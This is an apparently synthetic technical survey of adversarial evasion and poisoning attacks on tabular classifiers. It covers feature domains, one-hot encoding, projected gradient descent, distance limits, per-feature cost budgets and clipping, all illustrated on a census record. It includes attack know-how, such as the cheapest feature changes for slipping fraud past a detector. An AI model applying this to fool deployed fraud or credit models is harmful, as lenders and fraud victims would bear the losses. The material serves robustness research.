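# Adversarial and poisoning perturbations on tabular data: numeric bounds, categorical domains and mixed feature types

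## Tables, feature types and the two kinds of attack

An adversarial attack deliberately changes the data a machine-learning model receives to make the model err. Researchers developed most attack methods on images. In tabular data, each row, or record, describes one item, such as a loan applicant, patient or network connection, and each column, or feature, holds one property of that item. Banks, hospitals and security teams use classifiers (models that assign each record to a class) on such data, and some people have good reason to want a different result. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) describes a bank customer who enters false information in a loan application so that the model recommends approval instead of rejection.

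Every input in an image is a pixel value, an integer from 0 to 255, and a change of two units means much the same in any pixel. The columns of a table have no such common scale. Many values that a numerical method would produce are also impossible in a table, such as a person halfway between two occupations.

### A record and its features

The Adult dataset shows most of the difficulties. Barry Becker extracted it from the 1994 US census. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) contains 48,842 records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One record, in the copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a 39-year-old man with a bachelor's degree, a clerical job in state government and an income of $50,000 or less. The running example uses five of his features, with ranges taken from *Adult data set*, a description by SCI2S, a research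 group at the University of Granada.

| Feature | Type | Domain | Value in the record | Value as model input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | integer | 17 to 90 | 39 | 0.301 |
| Years-of-education code | ordinal | 1 to 16 | 13 | 0.800 |
| Weekly hours | integer | 1 to 99 | 40 | 0.398 |
| Capital gain | integer | 0 to 99,999 | 2,174 | 0.022 |
| Occupation | categorical | 14 categories | Adm-clerical | 14 numbers, a single 1 in ninth place |

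The domain of a feature is the set of values it may take. Some limits on a domain reflect how the dataset was selected more than they reflect people in general. Becker kept only persons over 16 who worked more than zero hours, so the minimum age is 17 and the minimum for hours worked is one.

A numeric feature holds an amount or a count. It is continuous if it can take any value in an interval, like the proportion of a web page's links that lead to other sites, and integer if only whole numbers make sense. An ordinal feature has ordered levels without equal distances between them. In the education code, for example, the steps from 1 to 2 and from 15 to 16 are numerically equal but represent very different amounts of schooling. A categorical feature takes its value from an unordered list, so no value lies between occupations such as Sales and Craft-repair.

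Sources sometimes disagree about a column's type. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's older list of attributes for the Adult dataset calls age continuous, while its table of variables lists age as an integer. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, an attack system for tables, count 13 features in Adult, of which seven are categorical, six are ordinal and none are continuous. The label matters because an attack that treats age as continuous can return a fractional age such as 39.4.

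Immutability is a different sort of property because it concerns the attacker. A feature is immutable if the attacker is assumed to be unable to change it. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give blood group and date of birth as examples, and note that attacks usually use a mask to restrict changes to the other features. Whether age in the Adult record is immutable depends on how the record reaches the model. Nobody can become younger, but an applicant who fills in a form can write a false age.

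Ben-Tov and colleagues sort the rules that a record must follow into two groups. Structure constraints govern the type and permitted values of a single feature. Relation constraints link several features, as when a total debt must equal the sum of a mortgage and a credit-card debt. For example, the full Adult dataset stores education twice, as a name and as a code. An attack that raises the code from 13 to 14 but leaves the name as "Bachelors" produces an inconsistent record, although each value is valid on its own.

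### From record to model input

A neural network computes with real numbers, so someone has to translate each record first. For numeric features the usual translations are two kinds of scaling, both standard tools in scikit-learn's *Preprocessing data*, the guide to a widely used Python library. Min-max scaling maps a feature's range onto the interval from 0 to 1:

$$x_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}$$

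A 40-hour week becomes (40 − 1)/(99 − 1), or 0.398, which is the calculation behind the last column of the table above. Standardization subtracts the feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a value of 1.5 is one and a half standard deviations above the mean. *TabKDE* (2026), a method for generating artificial tables, computes the mean and standard deviation from the training data and stores them to convert values back to the original units. An attacker who works on scaled inputs needs the same conversion to find the altered record's actual values.

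Models built from decision trees don't need scaled features because they only compare each value with a threshold. *Multimodal Prescriptive Deep Learning* (2025) therefore scales numeric features for its neural networks but gives its tree models the original values.

One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature with *k* categories into *k* numbers, with a 1 at the position of the current category and 0 elsewhere. The survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) gives the example of a feature with three colours, each of which becomes three numbers, so that red is (1, 0, 0) and the other two colours have their 1 in second or third place. The clerk's occupation takes up 14 numbers, and moving him to Sales changes the ninth from 1 to 0 and the fourth from 0 to 1. Because the network accepts any 14 numbers, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular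 Data Driven Models*, check altered records for three faults: a value other than 0 or 1, more than one active category, or no active category. An all-zero vector can be legitimate if someone has left a category's column out of the input, but a program cannot tell that case from a damaged record, so the researchers count it as invalid.

Integer codes are more compact and suit ordinal features, where a larger code means more. For occupation, they impose an order that doesn't exist. If Craft-repair is 2, Other-service is 3 and Sales is 4, the model receives Other-service as the midpoint between the other two. Learned embeddings avoid this by representing each category as a short vector of real numbers, which the network adjusts during training along with its other weights. Some architectures embed numeric features as well. Only 14 points in the embedding space represent an occupation, so an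 attacker again faces gaps between valid values.

### Evasion, poisoning and access to the model

In an evasion attack, the attacker edits a record that a trained model is about to classify. For example, the clerk reports 45 hours a week instead of 40, and the prediction flips. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters labelled training records, for instance by inserting clerks with 40-hour weeks and the label "over $50,000". Evasion affects only the edited record, but a poisoned model can misclassify records that the attacker never touched.

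NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks and subdivides poisoning by its aim. Availability poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, while targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a few chosen records. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern of feature values, called the trigger, in training records and later puts the same pattern into a record to be classified. Only backdoor poisoning requires control over both training and test data. The taxonomy also separates attackers who can assign labels from those who can alter only the features, whose attacks are called clean-label poisoning.

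Timing used to be enough to tell poisoning from evasion, and NIST still places poisoning in the training stage. Timing is a less clear guide for tabular foundation models, which are pretrained and predict a new record's label from a context, a set of labelled records that the user supplies with the new one. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tampered with the contexts given to two of these models, each containing 2,000 records. This tampering happens at prediction time, but it belongs with poisoning because it corrupts the examples the model uses to make its prediction.

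Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and training data. Few real attackers have this much access, but developers study this case because it shows how a model performs against the best-informed attacker. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit records and see the model's outputs, which may be probabilities or only class labels. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

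White-box methods mostly rely on gradients. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss (a number that measures how wrong a prediction is) to find, for every input, in which direction and how steeply the loss rises. A black-box attacker cannot compute this gradient directly. Decision trees, which remain common on tables, have no useful gradient even for the model's owner, because a tree's output stays flat between thresholds and jumps at them. In both cases, the attacker can use a surrogate, a differentiable model that imitates the real one. Nassiri and colleagues trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 128 units, to reproduce the probabilities that the victim model returned. They computed their attack on this network and then submitted the altered records to the victim. The two models agreed on about 98 to 99% of unaltered records, but this does not guarantee agreement on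 altered ones, so they counted only errors by the victim itself.

### Projected gradient descent

Most of the gradient-based methods in later sections build on projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack on image classifiers. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

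Here *x* is the original record, *xᵗ* its altered version after *t* steps, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's parameters and *L* the loss. The gradient ∇ has one entry per input. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every input with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size *α* in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then replaces the result with the nearest point in *x* + *S*, where *S* is the set of permitted changes.

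For example, an attack might start from the clerk's scaled hours, 0.398, with a step size of 0.02 and a maximum change of 0.05 in any input. If the loss rises with longer hours, two steps raise the value to 0.438. A third would raise it to 0.458, which is 0.06 above the start, so the projection reduces it to 0.448. In the original units, that is 44.9 hours a week, a value the Adult dataset cannot contain.

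The projection has to apply to the whole updated point. If it applied only to the step, it would limit each move but not their sum. (The background section of *CaFA* prints the formula with the projection around the step alone, though the system's own algorithm limits the altered record as a whole.) A single step from the original record, with *α* equal to the full permitted change, gives an older attack, the fast gradient sign method.

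PGD moves towards a local maximum of the loss, but a higher maximum may exist elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different maxima with nearly the same loss, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from images, where PGD may stop at any point in the permitted set, whereas in a table most of those points are not valid records.

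### Measuring the change and the success

The permitted set is usually a limit, the budget *ε*, on some distance between the original and the altered record. If *δᵢ* is the change in input *i*, the three common distances are:

- L-infinity, the largest single change: max |*δᵢ*|.
- L2, the Euclidean length of the change: the square root of the sum of the *δᵢ*².
- L0, the number of features that changed at all.

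Suppose the attacker raises the clerk's hours by 5 and his capital gain by 1,000. The L0 distance is 2. In the original units, the L-infinity distance is 1,000 and the L2 distance is barely more, so the change in hours has almost no effect on either. After min-max scaling, hours changes by 0.051 and capital gain by 0.010. The L-infinity distance is then 0.051 and the L2 distance is 0.052, mostly because of the change in hours. Under one-hot encoding, a change of occupation gives an L-infinity distance of 1, the same as moving scaled age from 17 to 90. The occupation change flips two inputs but alters only one feature, so it is counted here as an L0 distance of 1.

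The attack success rate is the proportion of attacked records that the model misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the proportion of altered records that it still classifies correctly. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, the two add up to 100% only if the attacker starts from records the model classified correctly. Nassiri and colleagues attack only such records, while Ballet and colleagues count every changed prediction, whether or not the original was correct. The formula in *CaFA* divides the number of misclassified records by the size of the whole test set. Read literally, it includes the model's ordinary errors, so a network with 86.1% accuracy on Adult, such as the one Ben-Tov and colleagues trained, would start at a success rate of 13.9% before anyone had changed a record.

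None of these measures account for whether the altered record could exist. The feasible success rate does, by counting a record only if the model misclassifies it and it satisfies the constraints. Suppose an attack makes the model misclassify 80 of 100 records it had classified correctly, but only 30 of those 80 satisfy the constraints. The success rate is 80% and the feasible success rate is 30%. Robust accuracy is 20%, or 70% if invalid attempts count as failed attacks.

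### Where the subject came from

Dyrmishi and colleagues credit Ballet and colleagues with the first treatment of attacks on tables in general, although a 2018 attack on network intrusion detection had already used tabular inputs. Ballet and colleagues' 2019 attack changed the features that a human expert would be least likely to check. It fooled neural networks on almost 95% of records, and its lowest success rate on any of the four credit datasets was 86%. These figures are weak evidence about mixed tables, because Ballet and colleagues treated whole-number features as continuous and dropped every unordered categorical feature, which would have removed the clerk's occupation.

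*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes how later work added what this first attempt had left out. Mathov and colleagues accounted for immutable features, feature types and ranges. Kireev and colleagues then weighed what each change costs the attacker against what it gains, and Simonetto's group added the relations between features.

By early 2025, Dyrmishi and colleagues had collected 61 evasion attacks from 53 studies in a systematic review that does not cover poisoning. Nineteen of the attacks use gradients, and 13 of those adapt attacks on images, mostly by adding a projection or a penalty for broken constraints. The reviewers infer that small changes to an image attack may be enough in many situations, but that categorical features and complex relations between columns often need specialized methods.

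## Why one perturbation limit for all features fails on a table, and what replaces it

An L-infinity limit lets every input change by up to *ε* and sets no other condition. For images, this reasonably describes a change that nobody would notice, but only because all the inputs share one scale, each can take practically any value in its range, each can change independently, and a small change doesn't alter the correct answer.

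Researchers have largely carried the limit over to tables. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 34 of the 53 studies in their review used an Lp norm (a distance such as L-infinity, L2 or L0) as an attack objective. They think this is probably because such norms fit existing attack methods and no standard alternative exists.

### The four premises on a census record

Min-max scaling puts every numeric feature between 0 and 1, but the same scaled change can still be large for one feature and small for another. A limit of 0.05 lets an attacker alter the clerk's age by 3.65 years, his weekly hours by 4.9 and his capital gain by $5,000. Since his capital gain is $2,174, the attacker could erase it or more than triple it. But one level of education is a fifteenth of that feature's range, or 0.067, so the same limit forbids any change in education. The range also depends on the most extreme values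 in the data, so a few very large capital gains loosen the limit on that feature for everybody. Dividing by the standard deviation instead changes how far each feature can move, but those amounts still depend on the spread of the data, which indicates little about what a change means or how hard it is to make.

The assumption that values are continuous fails for whole numbers, and more completely for categories. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) imagine a fraud detector that sees a transaction's amount and the device that sent it. They ask whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible. The question has no sensible answer, because a device type cannot change slightly. Even for the amount, they see no obvious point between $201 and $2,000 at which a change from $200 becomes perceptible.

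A box limits each feature independently, so it contains every combination of the permitted changes, including impossible ones. In the phishing dataset that Ben-Tov and colleagues used, one feature is the share of a page's links that are empty or lead back to the page, and another is the share that lead to other sites. The two shares cannot add up to more than 1. For a page with values of 0.60 and 0.40, a limit of 0.05 permits 0.65 and 0.45, which add up to 1.10, so no page could have them. PGD is particularly prone to producing such combinations because it changes every feature by the same amount at each step, so it often finishes in a corner of the box, where many features have changed as far as the limit allows.

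Finally, a small perturbation can change the correct answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". This changes only one feature, the smallest possible L0 perturbation, but a lender would now be right to refuse the loan. A model that switches from approval to refusal is therefore correct, but an evaluation that keeps the original label will count the switch as a successful attack.

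### What the limit does to a category

Since a genuine change of category flips two one-hot entries, its L-infinity size is always 1 and its L2 size is always

$$\sqrt{(-1)^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

whichever two categories are involved. Any L-infinity limit below 1 forbids every such swap. A limit of 1 permits all of them at once: the clerk can change his occupation, marital status and country of birth together, and also move every numeric feature from one end of its range to the other. No value of *ε* in between expresses the idea that one or two categories may change.

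L2 is a little more flexible because *m* swaps produce a distance of √(2*m*). A limit of 1.5 allows one swap, which has a distance of 1.41, but not two. However, it also allows two numeric features to cross their entire ranges, which produces the same distance as one swap.

Some attacks avoid the problem by letting the entries take fractional values and choosing a category at the end. Under a limit of *ε*, the active entry can fall to 1 − *ε* and any other can rise to *ε*. If the attack then picks the largest entry, it can change the category only when *ε* exceeds 0.5, and this threshold is the same for every categorical feature. Rounding each entry separately has the same threshold, but several entries may round up to 1 together. A graph of attack success against *ε* can therefore jump at 0.5 purely because of the encoding.

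Standardization produces a different distortion. If a share *p* of the records belongs to a category, that category's column has a mean of *p* and a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing by the standard deviation makes switching the category on or off cost

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Switching a category on or off counts as a change of 2 if half the records share it, 3.3 if a tenth do, about 10 if a hundredth do and about 32 if a thousandth do. The L-infinity size of a swap is the larger of the changes for the category left and the category entered. A limit of 3 would thus allow a move between two occupations that each hold 20% of the records, which has size 2.5, but would prevent anyone in an occupation with 10% of the records from leaving it. Rare categories look robust under this measure, although a person filling in a form can tick a rare box as easily as a common one.

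### What image attacks changed in practice

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) ran five image attacks on eleven tabular datasets and counted the columns each attack altered. Three of the datasets mix numeric and categorical features: Adult, COMPAS and Electricity. The benchmark scaled numeric features to between 0 and 1 and one-hot encoded the categorical ones, so Adult's eight categorical features became 99 of its 105 columns. The attacks targeted logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers designed for tables.

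Three of the attacks work within an L-infinity limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several small ones, and PGD adds a random starting point to BIM. The other two, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), search for a misclassified point at a small L2 distance. DeepFool treats the model as locally linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary, while C&W minimizes the distance plus a penalty for correct classification.

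FGSM, BIM, C&W and DeepFool changed between 0 and 1% of the categorical columns when attacking the neural networks, including the transformers. They mostly changed numeric columns, and on Electricity FGSM and BIM changed 99% of them. (He and colleagues give inconsistent figures for DeepFool, at least 72% of numeric columns in one place and 40 to 74% in another.) PGD, by contrast, changed about 50% of the categorical columns on every mixed dataset. Against logistic regression, FGSM, BIM and PGD all changed 40 to 52% of the categorical columns.

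The geometry of the encoding is enough to explain the pattern for attacks that minimize L2. Swapping one category for another in a one-hot encoding moves the input a distance of 1.41, but the average distance on Adult was at most 0.13 for C&W and 0.41 for DeepFool. These attacks will therefore make small numeric changes long before they change someone's occupation.

The FGSM results need another explanation, because FGSM changes every column that has a nonzero gradient. He et al. describe an algorithmic preference for continuous variables, but their counts are equally consistent with a simpler possibility, that almost no gradient reached the categorical columns in the neural networks.

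They also suggest that PGD's projection step helps it navigate the discrete space of categories, but the comparison with BIM points to the random start instead. If PGD adds a random number between −*ε* and *ε* to an entry of 0 and clips the result to between 0 and 1, the entry returns to 0 half the time and becomes a positive fraction the other half. An entry of 1 also changes half the time, so about 50% of the columns change before the attack computes its first gradient.

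The reported distances fit this account. When PGD attacked the ordinary neural network, its average L2 distance from the original Adult records was 4.42. He and colleagues give 0.3 as PGD's common limit for these comparisons, but moving all 105 columns by 0.3 would produce a distance of only 3.07. Their appendix lists 1 as the selected limit for this model and dataset. At that limit, the random start alone would produce a distance of about 4.1 in the 99 categorical columns.

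The altered columns cannot all be changes of category. Changing all eight categorical features in Adult alters at most 16 of the 99 columns, or 16%. The maximum is 32% for COMPAS and 29% for Electricity. A rate near 50% therefore shows that the attack broke the encoding in many records, and is not evidence that PGD is good at finding new categories.

The benchmark also bears on whether columns can be treated as independent. He et al. measured each altered record's Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between columns, and counted records beyond a statistical threshold as outliers. On Adult, nearly all the records from the three L-infinity attacks were outliers, compared with 14 to 34% for C&W and 20 to 46% for DeepFool. Categorical features aren't the only cause, because the Higgs dataset has 28 numeric features and no categorical ones, and in most cases every record altered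 by the L-infinity attacks was still an outlier, even though the average L2 distance never exceeded 0.25.

### Measuring the amount and the number of changes separately

Gower's distance, which He and colleagues recommend for future work, is one candidate to replace the norms. It divides each numeric change by the feature's range, counts each change of category as 1, and averages over the features. This removes the dependence on one-hot columns, but a change of occupation still counts as much as a change from the lowest age to the highest.

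Ben-Tov and colleagues keep the two kinds of feature apart. Their standardized L-infinity is the largest change among the ordered features, after dividing each change by the feature's range:

$$\text{standardized-}L_\infty(\delta) = \max_{i\ \text{ordered}} \left|\frac{\delta_i}{R_i}\right|$$

*δᵢ* is in the feature's original units, and *Rᵢ* is the width of its range. The formula leaves out categorical features, so the researchers also try to keep L0 small to limit changes to them. The table applies these measures to four changes in the clerk's record, with Gower's distance averaged over his five features.

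| Change | L-infinity on one-hot inputs | Gower's distance | Standardized L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours, 40 to 43 | 0.031 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 1 |
| Education code, 13 to 14 | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.067 | 1 |
| Capital gain, 2,174 to 99,999 | 0.978 | 0.196 | 0.978 | 1 |
| Occupation, Adm-clerical to Sales | 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 1 |

For a purely numeric record, standardized L-infinity is ordinary L-infinity after min-max scaling, and it has the same weaknesses. Ben-Tov and colleagues set the limit at 1/30. This allows the clerk three more hours of work and $3,333 more in capital gain, but it is only half of one level of education, so education cannot change from one valid code to another. The measure also does not limit changes to categories, so a record with a new occupation, marital status and country of birth is at distance 0 from the original.

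L0 has the opposite weakness. It counts all three of those swaps, but it treats three extra hours of work the same as a capital gain of almost $100,000. Using both measures makes up for much of what each one misses, because the first limits how far the ordered features move and L0 discourages the attack from changing many features of any type. Neither accounts for some category changes being harder to make than others.

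The researchers tried to carry out their attacks by hand on 11 real phishing pages, which showed what the two measures mean in practice. On one page, the attack required making the URL one character longer with one fewer digit, and adding a *mailto* function, which sends data by email. The limit on the amount of change kept the URL edits minor, whereas a drastic change might have required a new domain. Keeping L0 small reduced the number of different kinds of edits, since editing only the links is simpler than altering several interdependent parts of a page.

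Their comparison of costs with plain PGD is less informative. They chose each attack's settings for the highest feasible success rate, and they ran plain PGD with a limit of 100 on normalized inputs, which hardly restricts it. Its high cost is therefore little evidence of what PGD would change under a tight limit.

### Reducing the number of changed features

L0 is awkward for a gradient-based attack, because a count does not vary smoothly with the size of a change. Ben-Tov and colleagues approach it indirectly, with a procedure called CWL0 that they adapted from Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on images. CWL0 wraps around their tabular version of PGD and works by elimination:

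1. Run the attack and keep the resulting change *δ* and the gradient *g* of the loss at the altered record.
2. Give every feature the score *gᵢδᵢ*/*Rᵢ*. For a categorical feature, add up the scores of its one-hot columns.
3. Freeze the feature with the lowest score at its original value.
4. Run the attack again on the remaining features, and repeat until it stops improving or reaches a maximum number of rounds, which was 30 in the experiments.

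The score estimates how much a feature's change contributed to the loss. Suppose the attack has raised the clerk's age by 2 years and his hours by 3, and has moved him to Sales. If the loss rises by 0.5 per full range of age and by 2 per full range of hours, the score is 0.5 × 2/73, or 0.014, for age and 2 × 3/98, or 0.061, for hours. If the two altered occupation columns contribute 0.1 and 0.2, the score for occupation is their sum, 0.3. CWL0 freezes age because it has the lowest score, and the next run has to succeed by changing only hours and occupation.

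This example measures the gradient per full range and the change in original units, so dividing by *Rᵢ* makes the units match. If the gradient were also in original units, *gᵢδᵢ* would already estimate the change in loss, and dividing it by the range would tend to freeze features with wide ranges, such as capital gain, too early.

In the experiments, CWL0 cut the number of changed features by up to half compared with the underlying attack alone. Feasible and successful attacks changed 15 to 30% of the features on average, or between two and four of the 13 features in Adult. The averages exclude records on which the attack failed, and those records may have needed more changes. The procedure is also greedy. It never releases a feature it has frozen, so it can miss a smaller set of changes that includes that feature.

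### Weights for what an expert would check

Ballet and colleagues' 2019 attack, called LowProFool, keeps a single distance but gives each feature its own weight. As He and colleagues write it, the attack looks for a misclassified record that minimizes

$$\|\delta \odot v\|_p^2$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and *v* holds the weights. Each weight is the absolute value of the correlation between a feature and the correct label. The correlation stands in for how closely an expert would check the feature.

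Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.40 and another a weight of 0.02. Moving the first by 5% of its range adds 0.020 to the weighted distance, while moving the second by half its range adds 0.010. An attack that minimizes this distance will therefore favor the second change, although a value that far from normal may be the first thing a reviewer notices. Correlation is also a rough guide to importance. It captures only linear relations, so a feature for which both very low and very high values indicate risk can get a weight near zero. An unordered category has no single correlation to compute.

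Other researchers dispute that human attention is the right concern. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that Gressel and colleagues argue for judging the original object rather than its feature values. For example, the attack on the phishing page changed the *mailto* feature from false to true, the largest change possible for a binary feature, but the page looked exactly the same because Ben-Tov and colleagues put the function in code that never runs. Gressel's group also built an attack that reverses LowProFool's principle by changing the most informative features, because small changes to them have the largest effect.

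### Budgets in money

Kireev and colleagues propose replacing distance with the attacker's cost of making the change. A fraudster cares whether switching phones is worth the money, not whether it counts as a small change. Their attacker looks for any feasible record *x′* that the model misclassifies and whose cost *c*(*x*, *x′*) stays within a budget *ε*, now measured in dollars. The only restriction on the cost is that it must be zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise, so raising a value can cost more than lowering it, and each pair of categories can have its own cost. LowProFool is a special case in which feature importance determines the cost, except that it does not guarantee a feasible record.

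In the experiments, the cost of altering a record is the sum of the costs of its changed features. For IEEECIS, a dataset of about 600,000 card transactions, the researchers assumed $0.10 to disguise the type of device, $0.20 to register an email address at another domain and about $20 to buy a different type of payment card on a darknet market. On one-hot inputs, all three changes would be the same size under L-infinity.

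The attack changes one feature at a time. From the current record *v*, it examines each feasible record *t* that differs in a single feature, and it moves to the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{f(t) - f(v)}{c(v,t)}$$

where *f* is the model's score for the class that the attacker wants. In other words, it buys the largest improvement per dollar. Such a search can miss cheaper combinations, so Kireev and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search for the cheapest successful attack. The median attack cost no more than the minimum and the average was 1.8 times the minimum, although a few cost over 100 times as much.

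Averaged over three types of model, the attack succeeded in 45% of cases with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit. A card costs more than $10, so attacks with that budget could change only the device and the email domain, for a few cents each. A distance limit that forbade changes of category would have excluded all of these attacks.

A single budget for all records is also unsuitable because some records are worth more to the attacker than others. An attacker would not spend $20 on a card to push through a $15 transaction, but would for a $2,000 one. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost. If the attacker requires a profit of at least *τ*, the budget for a record with gain *g*(*x*) is *g*(*x*) − *τ*.

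Adversarial training teaches a model using attacked records. On a dataset of about 300,000 home-loan applications, training against one fixed budget gave little protection from attackers who adjusted their spending to the gain, and at one setting the attackers' profit rose. Training with a separate budget for each record improved robustness against both types of attacker.

The weak point is the prices. The figures for devices and email addresses are judgements about effort, and darknet prices change. The researchers point out that a defender needs only a lower bound, since a system that withstands cheap attacks also withstands the same attacks at a higher price. But an attacker who could spend 1,000 made high profits against a model trained for a budget of 10, and the researchers name the reliance on such estimates as their main limitation. Ben-Tov and colleagues object that someone has to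 set the prices by hand for each new domain, so they derive their own measures from the data. Adding up prices by feature also overstates the attacker's cost when one purchase changes several columns, as when a bought social-media account comes with its age, likes and reposts.

### When the correct answer changes too

None of these measures solves the problem of the unemployed applicant, and putting a price on changes can make it more visible. For the home-loan data, Kireev and colleagues assume that raising an applicant's income by $1 costs $1. But an applicant who really does earn $10,000 more may have become someone who will repay, so a model that now approves the loan could be right.

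They consider an attack a valid threat if the altered record is feasible, stays within budget and achieves the attacker's goal, and they reject the requirement that the record keep its correct label. This works well for fraud, since a transaction from a stolen card remains fraudulent whichever phone sends it, but less well for credit, where some features describe facts that determine the outcome.

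Whether approving an altered record is an error can depend on whether the attacker changed the facts or only the report of them. An unemployed applicant who writes "employed" on the form has not become more likely to repay, so approving him is an error. If he finds a job and writes the same word, the record is identical, but approval may be correct. No function of the original and altered records, whether a norm or a list of prices for changing each feature, can separate these cases, so the evaluator has to state how the features reach the model.

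Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only six of the 53 studies explicitly consider whether the altered record keeps its meaning. One of these, by Sheatsley and colleagues, restricts each feature to the values or range that occur among records of the same class. This would exclude some extreme changes, but not the change to "unemployed" if even a few unemployed people in the data had repaid their loans.

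Norms are still useful for measuring how sensitive a model is, even when they don't describe what an attacker could do. If a model changes its prediction when the clerk's week goes from 40 hours to 40.3, its decision boundary lies very close to his record, which is worth knowing even if no form accepts 40.3.

If someone proves that no point in a norm's box changes the prediction, then no valid record in the box changes it either, because the valid records are among those points. But finding a point that changes the prediction does not show that a valid record would, since the point may not be a valid record. A failed attack is not a proof of robustness, because a better attack might succeed. On one-hot inputs, a guarantee for any limit below 1 covers no change of category.

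Comparisons between models are meaningful if the models share the same data, scaling and encoding. On Adult, He and colleagues found that attacks needed a larger *ε* to succeed as often against the two transformers as against the ordinary neural network. Most of the attacks on these models barely changed the categorical columns, so the result mainly concerns sensitivity to numeric changes. The transformers could still be easy to fool by changing a categorical value such as occupation.

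## Keeping numeric features within range: clipping, rounding and step size

A numeric feature has to stay within its domain and close to its original value, and some features can change in only one direction. An attack has to satisfy all of these limits at every step without undoing the progress made by its gradient updates.

### The permitted interval

Suppose feature *i* has the original value *xᵢ* and a domain from *aᵢ* to *bᵢ*, so that its range has the width *Rᵢ* = *bᵢ* − *aᵢ*. If the attacker may change each feature by at most a share *ε* of its range, which is the standardized L-infinity limit, the feature can move between

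$$\ell_i = \max(a_i,\; x_i - \varepsilon R_i) \quad\text{and}\quad u_i = \min(b_i,\; x_i + \varepsilon R_i)$$

A one-way rule replaces one of these ends. If age may only rise, its lower end becomes the original age. For an immutable feature, both ends become the original value, so the attack can process it like any other feature without changing it. The constraint language in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* can express both rules (new age ≥ original age, or new age = original age) because it includes a feature's original value as a term.

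The table gives the intervals for the clerk from the Adult dataset at *ε* = 1/30, the setting Ben-Tov and colleagues used. The last column shows how far their attack moves each feature in one step, before rounding.

| Feature | Original value | Largest change | Permitted interval | Valid values | One step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 39 | 2.43 | 36.57 to 41.43 | 37 to 41 | 0.024 |
| Education code | 13 | 0.50 | 12.50 to 13.50 | 13 | 0.005 |
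| Weekly hours | 40 | 3.27 | 36.73 to 43.27 | 37 to 43 | 0.033 |
| Capital gain | 2,174 | 3,333 | 0 to 5,507 | 0 to 5,507 | 33.3 |

Age can move by two whole years in either direction, or only upward, to at most 41, if it may not fall. The education code stays at 13. An integer feature can change only if *εR* is at least 1, which at this setting requires a range at least 30 units wide. A count of dependents from 0 to 10 would also be fixed, although nobody declared either feature immutable. Robustness measured at this limit therefore doesn't cover changes to education. Doubling the limit to 1/15 would let the education code change by one level, but it would also let the clerk's age move by four years, his hours by six and his capital gain by $6,666.

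The interval for the clerk's capital gain starts at zero, because the domain does not allow negative values. Most people in the dataset have no capital gain, so a perturbation can only raise theirs, by at most $3,333, or a thirtieth of the range. Even so, that changes a person who reported no investment profit into one who did.

TabularBench, a software library for testing tabular models, gives one of its gradient attacks a default limit of 8/255, a value taken from image research, where pixels have 256 levels. On features scaled to between 0 and 1, this limit lets the attack change the clerk's age by up to 2.3 years and education by up to 0.47 of a level. Education changes only in whole levels, so this limit also keeps it fixed.

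### Why projection is clipping

Together, the intervals form a box whose sides have different lengths. After each step, PGD projects the updated point *y* onto this box by finding the point *z* that minimizes

$$\sum_i (y_i - z_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_i \le z_i \le u_i$$

Each term contains only one feature, and no feature's interval depends on another's value. The attack can therefore minimize each term separately, by leaving *yᵢ* alone if it is inside its interval and moving it to the nearer end if it is not:

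$$z_i = \min(\max(y_i, \ell_i), u_i)$$

This operation is called clipping. If a step changes the clerk's record to an age of 42, a 42-hour week and a capital gain of −$150, clipping reduces the age to 41.43, raises the capital gain to $0 and leaves the hours at 42.

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) points out that image attacks already keep values within range. Apart from the distance limit, a pixel's scaled value only has to lie between 0 and 1, which projection easily ensures. A table needs separate bounds for each column, but the same method works. If the domain and budget intervals overlap, an attack can clip to one and then the other, in either order, and get the same result as clipping once to the overlap.

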